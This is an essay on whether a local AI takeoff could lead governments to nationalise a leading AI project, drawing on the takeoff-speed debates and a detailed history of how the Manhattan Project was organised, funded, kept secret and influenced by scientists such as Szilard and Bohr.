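# Nationalised AI projects after a local takeoff: the Manhattan Project precedent and who could influence them

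## What are a local takeoff and a nationalised AI project?

A nationalised AI project is a government-owned or government-directed programme to develop advanced artificial intelligence. Private companies build most of today's leading models, and governments mostly buy from these companies or regulate them. That could change quickly if one company's systems pulled far ahead of everyone else's, because its government might see the company as a military asset or a threat. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The US Army took charge of the work in 1942.

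A local takeoff is a rapid rise in AI capability that happens mostly inside one project and leaves the rest of the world behind. In a diffuse takeoff, many projects share the rise and none gets far ahead. How fast capability rises is partly separate from how local the takeoff is, since it could rise quickly everywhere at once. Who controls the AI is also a separate question. Katja Grace points out in her reading-group guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that AI systems could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies.

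Governments would care about a local takeoff chiefly because it might bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chooses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the bar at "complete world domination", in a definition quoted at the start of Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* Military superiority is the obvious route to such an advantage, but the essay, which Forethought calls speculative, explores whether the country that leads in AI could instead outgrow the others economically, without attacking anyone.

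The mechanism people usually have in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that writers use the phrase loosely, and prefers to ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI alone is enough to speed up AI progress, without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Full automation of research does not guarantee this, because new ideas might get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. The mathematician I. J. Good was therefore too confident when he wrote in 1965 that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines.

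### How a lead grows and shrinks

Suppose two projects, A and B, improve along the same path, with B six months behind. A project's algorithmic efficiency is higher the less compute (processing power) it needs to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling in efficiency each year as their working figure. At that rate, A gets about 1.7 times (the square root of three) as much out of each chip as B does.

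Now suppose that A's AI systems take over most of its research and make progress ten times faster. Six months later, A has made five years of progress at the old rate, while B is about to begin its own speed-up. A's advantage is now three to the fifth power, or 243 times, even though B is still six months behind.

Ideas can also leak from A to B when staff change jobs, papers come out or spies copy files. If B learns everything that A knew a month ago, A's advantage drops from 243 times to about 2.5 times. At the ordinary pace, the same leak would leave A only 10 per cent ahead.

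The example assumes the speed-up. Whether a project speeds up without outside help depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is below 1, growth slows as a project advances, and a follower on the same path catches up in relative terms. If it is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio between A and B stays fixed. If it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating and the ratio widens by itself until the project reaches some limit.

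A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers a more extreme case, a hundredfold speed-up, and argues from the scenario *AI 2027* that a project six months behind would not yet match the best human researchers. Grace raises an opposing consideration, that until a project's own AI does most of the improving, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world must be improving at a similar pace.

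### Yudkowsky against Hanson

In late 2008, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and economist Robin Hanson argued at length, mainly on the blog Overcoming Bias, about whether one AI project could outrun all the others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the exchange in 2013 as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for a fast, local jump in capability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes a statement by Yudkowsky in which "fast" means weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

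Yudkowsky argued that, historically, whatever did the improving stayed more or less fixed while its products accumulated. Natural selection produced brains that did not redesign natural selection, and people invented science, which has not yet redesigned the brain. An AI able to redesign itself would have no such fixed part. He compared the change to a wheelbarrow whose speed depends on how far somebody has already pushed it. He expected such a system either to stall, because it was too weak to improve itself much, or to pass a threshold and improve very rapidly. He thought a smooth path between the two would require an unlikely coincidence. As evidence that returns do not diminish too early, he cited human evolution, in which roughly constant selection pressure produced humans without each further step taking exponentially longer.

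Hanson (2008), in *AI Go Foom*, restated the argument and then criticised it over several posts. He estimated that a system would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, to go from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected some years to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before the AI had advanced nanotechnology. Hanson also thought the same mathematics would predict explosive growth where it doesn't occur. Economies are full of loops in which two factors speed each other up, and the result is usually just exponential growth. He argued that anyone can build a model of explosive growth by choosing two factors that reinforce each other and leaving out diminishing returns.

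Yudkowsky answered that human thinking has so many visible flaws that just correcting them would speed up the cognitive part of science a thousandfold. Hanson did not see how that followed, since he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He also expected AI developers to buy and sell improved parts of minds, as firms in other industries trade components. Such trade would make a local takeoff less likely, because a project that trades its improvements finds it hard to stay far ahead.

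Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had measurements of the loop, but they seem to have been asking the same question. Yudkowsky's threshold and Hanson's demand for a loop "much stronger than contrary muting effects" both amount to asking whether the elasticity exceeds 1.

A short exchange near the end matters more for governments than the mathematics does. Yudkowsky had conceded that the AI's rise might take two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought maintaining security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

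According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side of the dispute. As a test of that view, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far outside modern experience. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. A slow takeoff would not settle whether the takeoff is local. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued by analogy with historical cases that one project could win even then.

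### Bostrom on the size and detection of the winning project

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on whether a single project would dictate the future. In Grace's summary, leading projects in past technological races were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the takeoff was fast, that lead might be enough for one project to dictate the future. A second project could begin its own takeoff before the leader had finished and still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence.

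Bostrom thought that reaching superintelligence by a route other than AI would probably take a big project. He was less sure about AI, because a small team might be able to finish the work if most of the necessary insights had already accumulated in the open. He also distinguished the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. This distinction is useful here because a government can take over a project without adding any researchers.

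States that saw an intelligence explosion coming might want to monitor or seize the leading projects. Very large projects would be easy to monitor, but small ones designed for secrecy from the start would be hard to trace. Authorities might also fail to understand what they were seeing, for instance if companies and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous.

The scenario of a small, hidden team looks less plausible than it did in 2014. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. They think rivals can probably see a good deal of this work, but warn that this could change. A state could more easily miss a change of pace inside a company it already knows well.

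Christiano contributed a dissenting view to Grace's guide. He wrote that new technologies normally spread because a small group earns more by selling or leasing an invention than by keeping it to itself. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need about a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader objected that the team would only have to match the parts of the world that matter, such as the armies, rather than the whole economy. Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate the dominant firm's assets by force before the firm could start taking theirs. His 10,000-fold figure is now dated. By the same reasoning, a company that spends 100 billion dollars needs a hundredfold gain, which is still enormous but much less far-fetched.

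### From customer to owner

"Nationalisation" covers a wide range of arrangements, and much of the confusion about it comes from treating ownership and control as the same thing. In full nationalisation, the state takes ownership of an AI company or its essential assets. In soft nationalisation, the state gains control through contracts, shares, security rules or pressure while the company stays privately owned. A centralised project is a single state-directed programme that brings together a country's most advanced AI development, whoever owns the parts.

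| State's role | Who owns the assets | Who directs the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Private investors | The company | An agency that buys chatbot licences |
| Regulator | Private investors | The company, within legal limits | Safety or reporting rules for AI models |
| Main buyer | Private investors | The state sets specifications and secrecy rules for its contracts | A defence contractor building a fighter jet |
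| Soft controller | Mostly private investors | The company, with the state able to steer or veto major decisions | A company under binding security rules and a state shareholding |
| Director of a programme | Mixed, or the state | The state | The Manhattan Project |
| Owner | The state | Managers who answer to the state | A state-owned electricity company |

The Manhattan Project is hard to place on any single scale of nationalisation. The government owned the main plants and what they produced, and an army general ran the programme, but private companies and universities operated many of the sites under contract. A state-owned company is more nationalised in terms of ownership, but its managers may have much more day-to-day freedom than the wartime contractors had.

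In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) treat massive funding and strategic urgency as the essential features of a modern Manhattan Project. They think the state could supply both by covertly supporting private companies spread across the country, without building a secret town in the desert. They put the original project's peak cost at about 0.4 per cent of US output, equivalent to roughly 80 billion dollars a year in the economy of 2020. Money helps only once researchers can split a problem into parts and work on them in parallel. In 1932, they argue, even 40 per cent of national output would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935. Several American technology companies now spend more than 80 billion dollars a year on data centres and equipment, a scale that Levin and Maas reasonably thought in 2020 was beyond the private sector.

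Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, describe a more ambitious scenario, a "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They draw this scenario partly from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. They contrast it with a "Light-Touch" world close to the present one, which they doubt can last once AI becomes important to armies and economies.

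### Where the evidence stands in late 2026

AI models have improved so fast that existing tests can no longer measure the best of them precisely. The research organisation METR estimates models' "time horizons", meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, cites METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models. That is near the top of what METR can measure without new tasks. Such a lower bound is enough to confirm that models have become much more capable, but not to show whether progress is now speeding up, as someone looking for a takeoff would need to know.

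Evidence from inside the companies is more direct but harder to check. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company made the ratings itself, with help from its own models. It also reported finding no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

Cunningham and colleagues try to turn such evidence into a test. For a self-sustaining acceleration, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1:

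1. The return to research, meaning how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of about 1.
2. The response of AI capability to efficiency. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, and put this response at about 6.5, so that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
3. The gain in research productivity from one more point of capability.

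If the other two factors are 1 and 6.5, the third must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the product to reach the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, based on engineers' reports of their own speed-up. The product is then about 0.6, which is below the threshold, though they think the return has been rising.

The 9 per cent figure deserves little confidence. Technical workers in a METR survey put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, while an Anthropic document on Mythos Preview gives about 4 times. The companies also publish almost nothing on how much they spend running AI systems for research. Bottlenecks could also weaken the loop. By one estimate, 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, and cleverer AI researchers would still need chips to test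 their ideas. AI might also speed up only some parts of the work, in which case growth would surge and then stall because of the slower parts.

An elasticity above 1 would not by itself make a takeoff local, since several companies could reach that level within weeks of one another. The first to reach it might gain a financial advantage, because better models bring in revenue and investment, which buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this feedback loop already operates within individual firms.

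So far the leading companies have stayed close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from March 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. On the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time, and to that of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored 1,424, only about 61 per cent of the time. The one modest sign of divergence is that the best closed model led the best freely downloadable one by 3.3 per cent, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024.

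These figures are evidence against a local takeoff up to March 2026, but weaker evidence than they seem. All four leaders have since released newer models. Arena's voters judge how well a model answers members of the public, so a company could pull ahead in automated research long before they noticed. The first signs would probably appear in the unreleased systems a company uses for its own research, and no public ranking covers those systems.

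## How was the Manhattan Project organised and kept under control?

At the start of 1939, the people who understood what uranium might do were academic physicists, and they had to persuade a government that had not been paying attention to the subject. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Each split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split more atoms. This chain reaction can generate power if it is controlled and cause an explosion if it is not.

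### From the universities to the Army

Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt on 2 August 1939 to warn him that atomic bombs were conceivable. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, helped him draft the letter. Einstein also pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the department's short official history, describes how Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, presented the letter at the White House on 11 October. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first but came round over breakfast the next morning.

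Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which had civilian and military members and first met on 21 October 1939. The first federal money, 6,000 dollars in February 1940, bought materials for chain-reaction experiments by Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi at Columbia University. Private foundations were still paying for most uranium research. Many scientists thought the government was too slow, though Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939.

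Vannevar Bush ran the Carnegie Institution, a private research body. In June 1940, with France about to fall, he got Roosevelt's approval in less than ten minutes for a National Defense Research Committee with himself at its head. It absorbed the Uranium Committee and dropped the military members. Bush also barred foreign-born scientists from membership and stopped further publication on uranium, so the secrecy began under civilian scientists, two years before the Army took over.

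Bush still wanted evidence that a bomb could matter in the coming war. He had the National Academy of Sciences review the research in the spring and summer of 1941, but both reports disappointed him. According to the first, a bomb would not be ready before 1945. Then a draft report arrived from a British committee code-named MAUD, which had concluded that about ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that one could be ready in roughly two years. This forecast proved less accurate than the American one, but Gosling thinks the report turned the American effort around.

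On 9 October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. Roosevelt told him to push research and development as fast as possible and let him discuss construction with the Army. He kept the decision to begin production for himself and said he could find the money. In November, a third Academy review estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost 50 to 100 million dollars, a small fraction of the eventual cost. Roosevelt returned the review in January 1942 with a handwritten "OK" and a suggestion that Bush keep it in his own safe.

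By May 1942 the scientists in charge still could not tell which of four methods of making bomb material would work, so they recommended pushing all four towards full production. That meant building huge factories, which the Army Corps of Engineers knew how to do. Putting the work under the military would also help keep it secret. Bush negotiated a split that gave the Army about 60 per cent of the proposed 1943 budget and left the university research and pilot plants with his own agency, by now called the Office of Scientific Research and Development.

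The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942 and named it after its first headquarters in New York. Its first head, Colonel James Marshall, was cautious and delayed buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. On 17 September the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the Pentagon's construction. Within two days Groves had moved to acquire the site and secured the project a higher priority for scarce materials.

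Groves acted before the science was finished. On 1 December he told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building facilities to make plutonium, a newly discovered element that could also fuel a bomb. The next afternoon, Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, on which the whole method depended. Roosevelt approved full-scale construction, at a cost of 500 million dollars, on 28 December. By then a series of smaller approvals had made it hard for him to refuse, which supports Gosling's argument that no single decision created the project.

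### Who could overrule whom

A handful of people controlled the project, and several of them sat at more than one level.

| Person or group | Members | Main decisions | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Roosevelt, then Harry Truman from April 1945 | Start of production, overall funding, agreements with foreign leaders | Nobody in the executive branch; Congress could refuse money |
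| Top Policy Group | Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, Bush, Harvard president James Conant | Broad policy | The president |
| Military Policy Committee | Bush (with Conant as his alternate), General Wilhelm Styer, Admiral William Purnell | Plans for making and using the bombs | The Top Policy Group and the president |
| Project commander | Groves | Sites, contracts, schedules, security | Stimson and George Marshall |
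| Laboratory directors and company managers | J. Robert Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, Arthur Compton in Chicago, and others | Scientific and engineering work at their own sites | Groves |

Until Truman succeeded Roosevelt, nine men filled the top four rows. On the day of the Hiroshima bombing, Stimson (1945) said in *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson* that Groves had "complete executive charge" and was directly responsible to Stimson and the chief of staff. Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that he sat with the Military Policy Committee and acted as its executive officer. He could therefore help shape the policies he carried out. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account that the government published in August 1945, shows that foreign relations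 stayed with the president.

The committee had a wide remit. According to the researcher Arjun Makhijani, on 5 May 1943 it discussed staffing, technical problems, a study of radioactive poisons and where to use the first bomb. It also considered a cover story to leak to the people living around Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico.

Scientists lost formal authority as the project shifted from research to production. In November 1942 the Military Policy Committee, advised by Groves and Conant, cancelled one of the four production methods and sent the other three straight to full scale. The scientists' executive committee ratified the choice two days later. Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, had no seat on either policy committee. His influence came from knowing things Groves needed to know. In 1943 he warned that a bomb would take three times as much material as people had thought.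 Lawrence used the warning to lobby for more machines, and Groves doubled the size of the plant that used Lawrence's method.

A laboratory director could make a potentially dangerous decision that his superiors reviewed only afterwards. Compton decided to build Fermi's experimental reactor under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago without telling Groves or the scientists' executive committee. When they found out, they had to consider whether a chain reaction could run out of control in a crowded city. Groves and a group of scientists took several days to satisfy themselves that the danger was small, and the experiment went ahead safely.

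Technical problems also limited what Groves could achieve by giving orders. In January 1943 he demanded that the first "racetrack", an oval of magnets and vacuum tanks for separating uranium, be running by 1 July, although engineers were still changing the design of the tanks. In trials that autumn the tanks leaked and the magnets short-circuited, and Groves shut the racetrack down in December. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944.

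Once the bombs were ready to leave for the Pacific, the ordinary military command took over part of the authority. A memorandum of 24 July 1945 in the National Security Archive (1945) gave Groves overall direction of the project but routed instructions about targets through the commander of the Army's strategic air forces. Groves's deputy and Admiral Purnell were to be at the base to coordinate with that commander and others.

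### An industry built under contract

The United States had no nuclear weapons industry to nationalise in 1942. No company made uranium-235 in quantity, and chemists produced the first microscopic sample of pure plutonium only that August. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) describes how the work went from "literally table-top science" in 1939 to a full production system by late summer 1945. The government paid for new factories and hired companies to design, build and run them.

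The main sites were Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Hanford in Washington state and Los Alamos. The government owned the plants, the land and even the towns. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee Eastman ran the electromagnetic plant, where the racetracks were, and Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant, which separated uranium by pumping it as a gas through fine membranes. DuPont built and ran Hanford, which made plutonium. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, but the Army kept this secret until September 1945. Smaller sites made parts or did research. A map in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, a repost of an article by Wellerstein, marks several hundred locations.

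Groves persuaded DuPont to join by telling its managers that the project had high priority with the president and could affect the outcome of the war. They resisted, warning him that the chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was low, but they agreed. According to an official history on the website of the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), the government paid DuPont's costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar, kept all patent rights and indemnified the company. DuPont's leaders wanted no profit because critics had called the firm a "merchant of death" after the First World War. They also said they did not intend to stay in the atomic weapons business.

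DuPont did not stay out of nuclear weapons work for long. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the company waited years for its one-dollar fee for the $350 million Hanford plant because the contract took so long to wind up. By then it had agreed to build the government's hydrogen bomb plant for another dollar.

Under these contracts, the Army got experienced managers and engineers without having to train its own, and the companies got a customer that carried the financial risk. The plants used processes that no one had tested at scale. A private investor would probably have wanted to see a pilot plant first, but Groves skipped that stage for the main processes.

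The state took control of the few valuable things that already existed. It acquired about 59,000 acres at Oak Ridge and moved out the families who farmed there. Everyone on the project, including scientists and industrial employees, had to assign the government the rights to any relevant invention. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed nearly 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury and wound it into magnet coils.

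Uranium ore was the most important of these assets, and the richest deposits were in the Belgian Congo. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, set up a joint trust with $25 million to buy ore, and Groves chaired it. A further agreement with Belgium secured a large quantity of Congolese ore and some control over the rest for ten years. Groves's memorandum included a defence of the president's constitutional power to make such an arrangement on his own authority. The trust grew out of the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, which brought British scientists into the project and gave Britain a right of consent over the bomb's use.

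### Money and people

Stimson put the project's funds at 1.95 billion dollars up to 30 June 1945. The standard official history, Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's *The New World* (1962), has a table of monthly spending, which a reader copied out beneath Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*. The table adds up to about 1.66 billion dollars by the same date and 2.19 billion by the end of 1946. The difference at mid-1945 is probably money the project had committed but not yet paid out. Groves's chief aide recalled in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview (Part 3)* that the project always kept enough money in hand to cover its commitments and the cost of closing everything down.

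Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 111 million dollars in August 1944, four and a half years after the first 6,000 dollars. The total for 1944 was 939 million dollars, about 0.4 per cent of a national output of roughly 220 billion, which matches Levin and Maas's figure. Wellerstein estimates that the bomb accounted for a little under 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the Second World War.

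The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, about 0.2 per cent of the American labour force. Wellerstein thinks this figure is misleading because turnover was high. Construction at Hanford lost a fifth of its workers in an average month, and resignations outnumbered dismissals by three to one. He puts total hires to the end of 1946 at about 610,000, though some people may be counted twice, and estimates that roughly 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945.

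Few of the project's workers were designing bombs. In April 1945 Groves counted about 79,000 workers at Oak Ridge and 6,100 at Los Alamos. Most of the effort went into producing fissile material, which is why the project needed so much land and electricity.

### Secrecy, Congress and the spies

Groves relied on compartmentalisation, the rule that each worker learns only what the job requires. Stimson said only "a few highly placed persons in Government and science" knew the whole story. Many workers found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Newspapers agreed to avoid words such as "plutonium" and "fission". Even written reports to Roosevelt went back to Groves after the president read them, so that only one set existed.

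The official reasons for secrecy were to deny information to the enemy and preserve surprise. Gosling calls it "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves choose sites and spend money without the usual political bargaining, as long as the White House supported him.

Congress had little means of checking Groves. His memorandum lists seven members who knew the project's general purpose: four senators, the Speaker of the House and the two House party leaders. The other 524 voted for appropriations on assurances from Secretary of War Stimson and George Marshall that the money was essential. When members asked questions on behalf of constituents, the War Department told them it could not answer for reasons of military security. Nichols recalled that the project never asked at the outset for enough money to finish the job. It periodically gave the president cost estimates, and his approval let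 Stimson find the funds.

Stimson admitted that Congress could not monitor the spending closely and said that eminent scientists and industrialists had reviewed the work instead. Some of these reviews changed plans, but they were not as independent as an outside audit would be. In November 1942, for instance, Groves appointed a review committee of a chemical engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three representatives of DuPont, the company he was recruiting to build the plutonium works.

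Secrecy hampered the technical work too. Roosevelt had told the Army to keep the Navy out of its deliberations, although Admiral Purnell sat on the Military Policy Committee. A Navy laboratory was developing another way to enrich uranium. Bush and Conant had known about it since 1942 but thought it too slow to help much, and Groves had not kept up with its progress. In April 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Groves to suggest using it to supply the struggling electromagnetic plant, and Groves quickly had a version built at Oak Ridge. Secrecy also left gaps in the record. Smyth warned that documents from the early years often omitted plutonium, and even the bomb itself.

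Information still leaked from the project. The Federation of American Scientists' post *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) takes its count from the Army's own history of the project. The count doesn't measure how much harm the leaks did, since one well-placed spy could do more damage than many careless remarks.

In April 1945 Groves assured Stimson that Army intelligence and the FBI had "carefully watched" Soviet attempts to learn about the project since early 1943. But they had missed at least two spies at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and confessed only in 1950. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was about 19 when he volunteered information on the same weapon in 1944. Prosecutors never charged him, and the public learned of his role in the mid-1990s,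 after the US government released decoded Soviet messages.

Compartmentalisation worked least well against people like Fuchs and Hall. A machine operator at Oak Ridge who did not know what the plant was for had little to betray, but the physicists at Los Alamos had to understand how the weapon fitted together to design it. Compartmentalisation could not stop them from passing on what they needed to know for their work.

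The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, using a copy of the American plutonium design. Historians still disagree about how much time the spies saved. Even with the spies' help, the Soviets had to build an industry, which took about 600,000 people according to one estimate cited by Wellerstein, roughly as many as the Americans had hired.

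## Who tried to influence the Manhattan Project, and what did they change?

Fuchs and Hall changed the results of the Manhattan Project by breaking its rules. Physicists, British officials, members of the American government and eventually Congress tried to change the project more openly, by arguing about how secret the work should be, how to use the bomb and who should control it after the war. Their attempts began before the project existed and continued until the end of 1946, and most of the attempts failed.

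### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear weapons years before anybody knew how to make one. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart reconstructed his campaign from private letters and interviews. In 1934 Szilard patented the idea of a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The next year he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and they suspected he wanted the patent for money.

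When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep the work at Columbia University secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that being cautious meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen.

The next step was to find out whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Only Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris was doing the same kind of experiment as the physicists at Columbia. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that secrecy might become necessary and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but didn't mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the news that fission releases neutrons.

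The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, which convinced Szilard that the world was "headed for grief", as OSTI quotes him. He and the physicist Edward Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to have their papers held back. They then came close to an international agreement under which physicists would still send papers to journals, to get credit for their discoveries, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that fission could cause a devastating explosion.

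Joliot refused in early April because he believed in open science and needed published results to raise money for nuclear power research. A mistaken press report had also convinced his team that the Washington group had announced the main discovery. Weart thinks the French might have taken the scheme more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it, since they knew it only as the idea of two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Smyth later listed Fermi among the campaign's instigators, but the letters and recollections in Weart's account show that Fermi repeatedly resisted it.

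On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany wrote to two government departments about it, and a British physicist warned his own government.

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold one that pointed the way to plutonium. He also asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could slow them in a reactor without stopping the chain reaction. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept quiet after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to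 a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained enough of.

In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit used his seat on a National Research Council committee to write to the editors of scientific journals. They agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks, Breit and his colleagues had stopped the publication of sensitive American work on fission, at about the time Vannevar Bush's new defence committee was taking over uranium research.

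Weart believes that publication of the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace was more cautious in her case study of Szilard, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015). She concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this might not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. She also found that his patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military, and that the committee Roosevelt set up after Einstein's letter did not seem to have caused the later acceleration. MIRI warns that nobody had separately checked these conclusions. Grace's caution about Germany seems right, since even with a working reactor the Germans would have been a long way from having the factories needed for a bomb.

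### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

British intelligence smuggled Bohr out of occupied Europe in October 1943. He soon began to argue that the United States and Britain should try to agree with the Soviet Union on international control of the bomb before they used it. Otherwise, he thought, the wartime allies would end up in a nuclear arms race.

Bohr had more help than most accounts suggest. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, uses British archives to show that senior officials coached him and arranged his access. The most important was Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British atomic programme, who had once researched the chemistry of uranium. In March 1944 Anderson told Churchill that the world would have either international control or an arms race, and asked him to brief the War Cabinet and the military chiefs. Churchill refused, writing "What can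 they do about it?" beside one such request.

Anderson hoped a famous physicist might succeed where he had failed. On 16 May Bohr met Churchill and his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, for half an hour. Bohr mumbled, and Churchill kept interrupting him to talk to Cherwell about other things. When Bohr asked whether he could at least write to him, Churchill said he would be honoured to receive a letter, but not one about politics.

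The officials then tried to reach Churchill through Roosevelt. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge who knew both Bohr and the president, helped arrange a meeting between them on 26 August. Bohr came away thinking that Roosevelt was sympathetic. Three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at the president's home in Hyde Park, New York, and signed a secret memorandum that rejected the proposal.

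Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* gives the text of the agreement ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for atomic work). Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", who should be warned that the bombing would continue until they surrendered. They promised each other full cooperation on atomic energy after the war. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

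That suspicion probably did not come from the people responsible for security. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), written a few days later, Bush reported that he and General Groves saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret matters. Hymans suspects that Churchill attacked Bohr to warn off Anderson without openly fighting his own advisers. If so, it worked, because the advisers defended Bohr's character but stopped pushing his proposal. In July 1945, Anderson kept Bohr in London until after the bombing by failing to find him a flight.

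Hymans also argues that Anderson gave Bohr the idea of international control. The evidence for this is weaker. It is mainly a letter in which Bohr thanked Anderson for an earlier conversation and said he had been thinking about the problem ever since. Anderson was a minister whose help Bohr wanted, so Bohr had reason to be generous with credit.

### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he wrote some forty years later, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, when it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their own project, Rotblat asked to leave.

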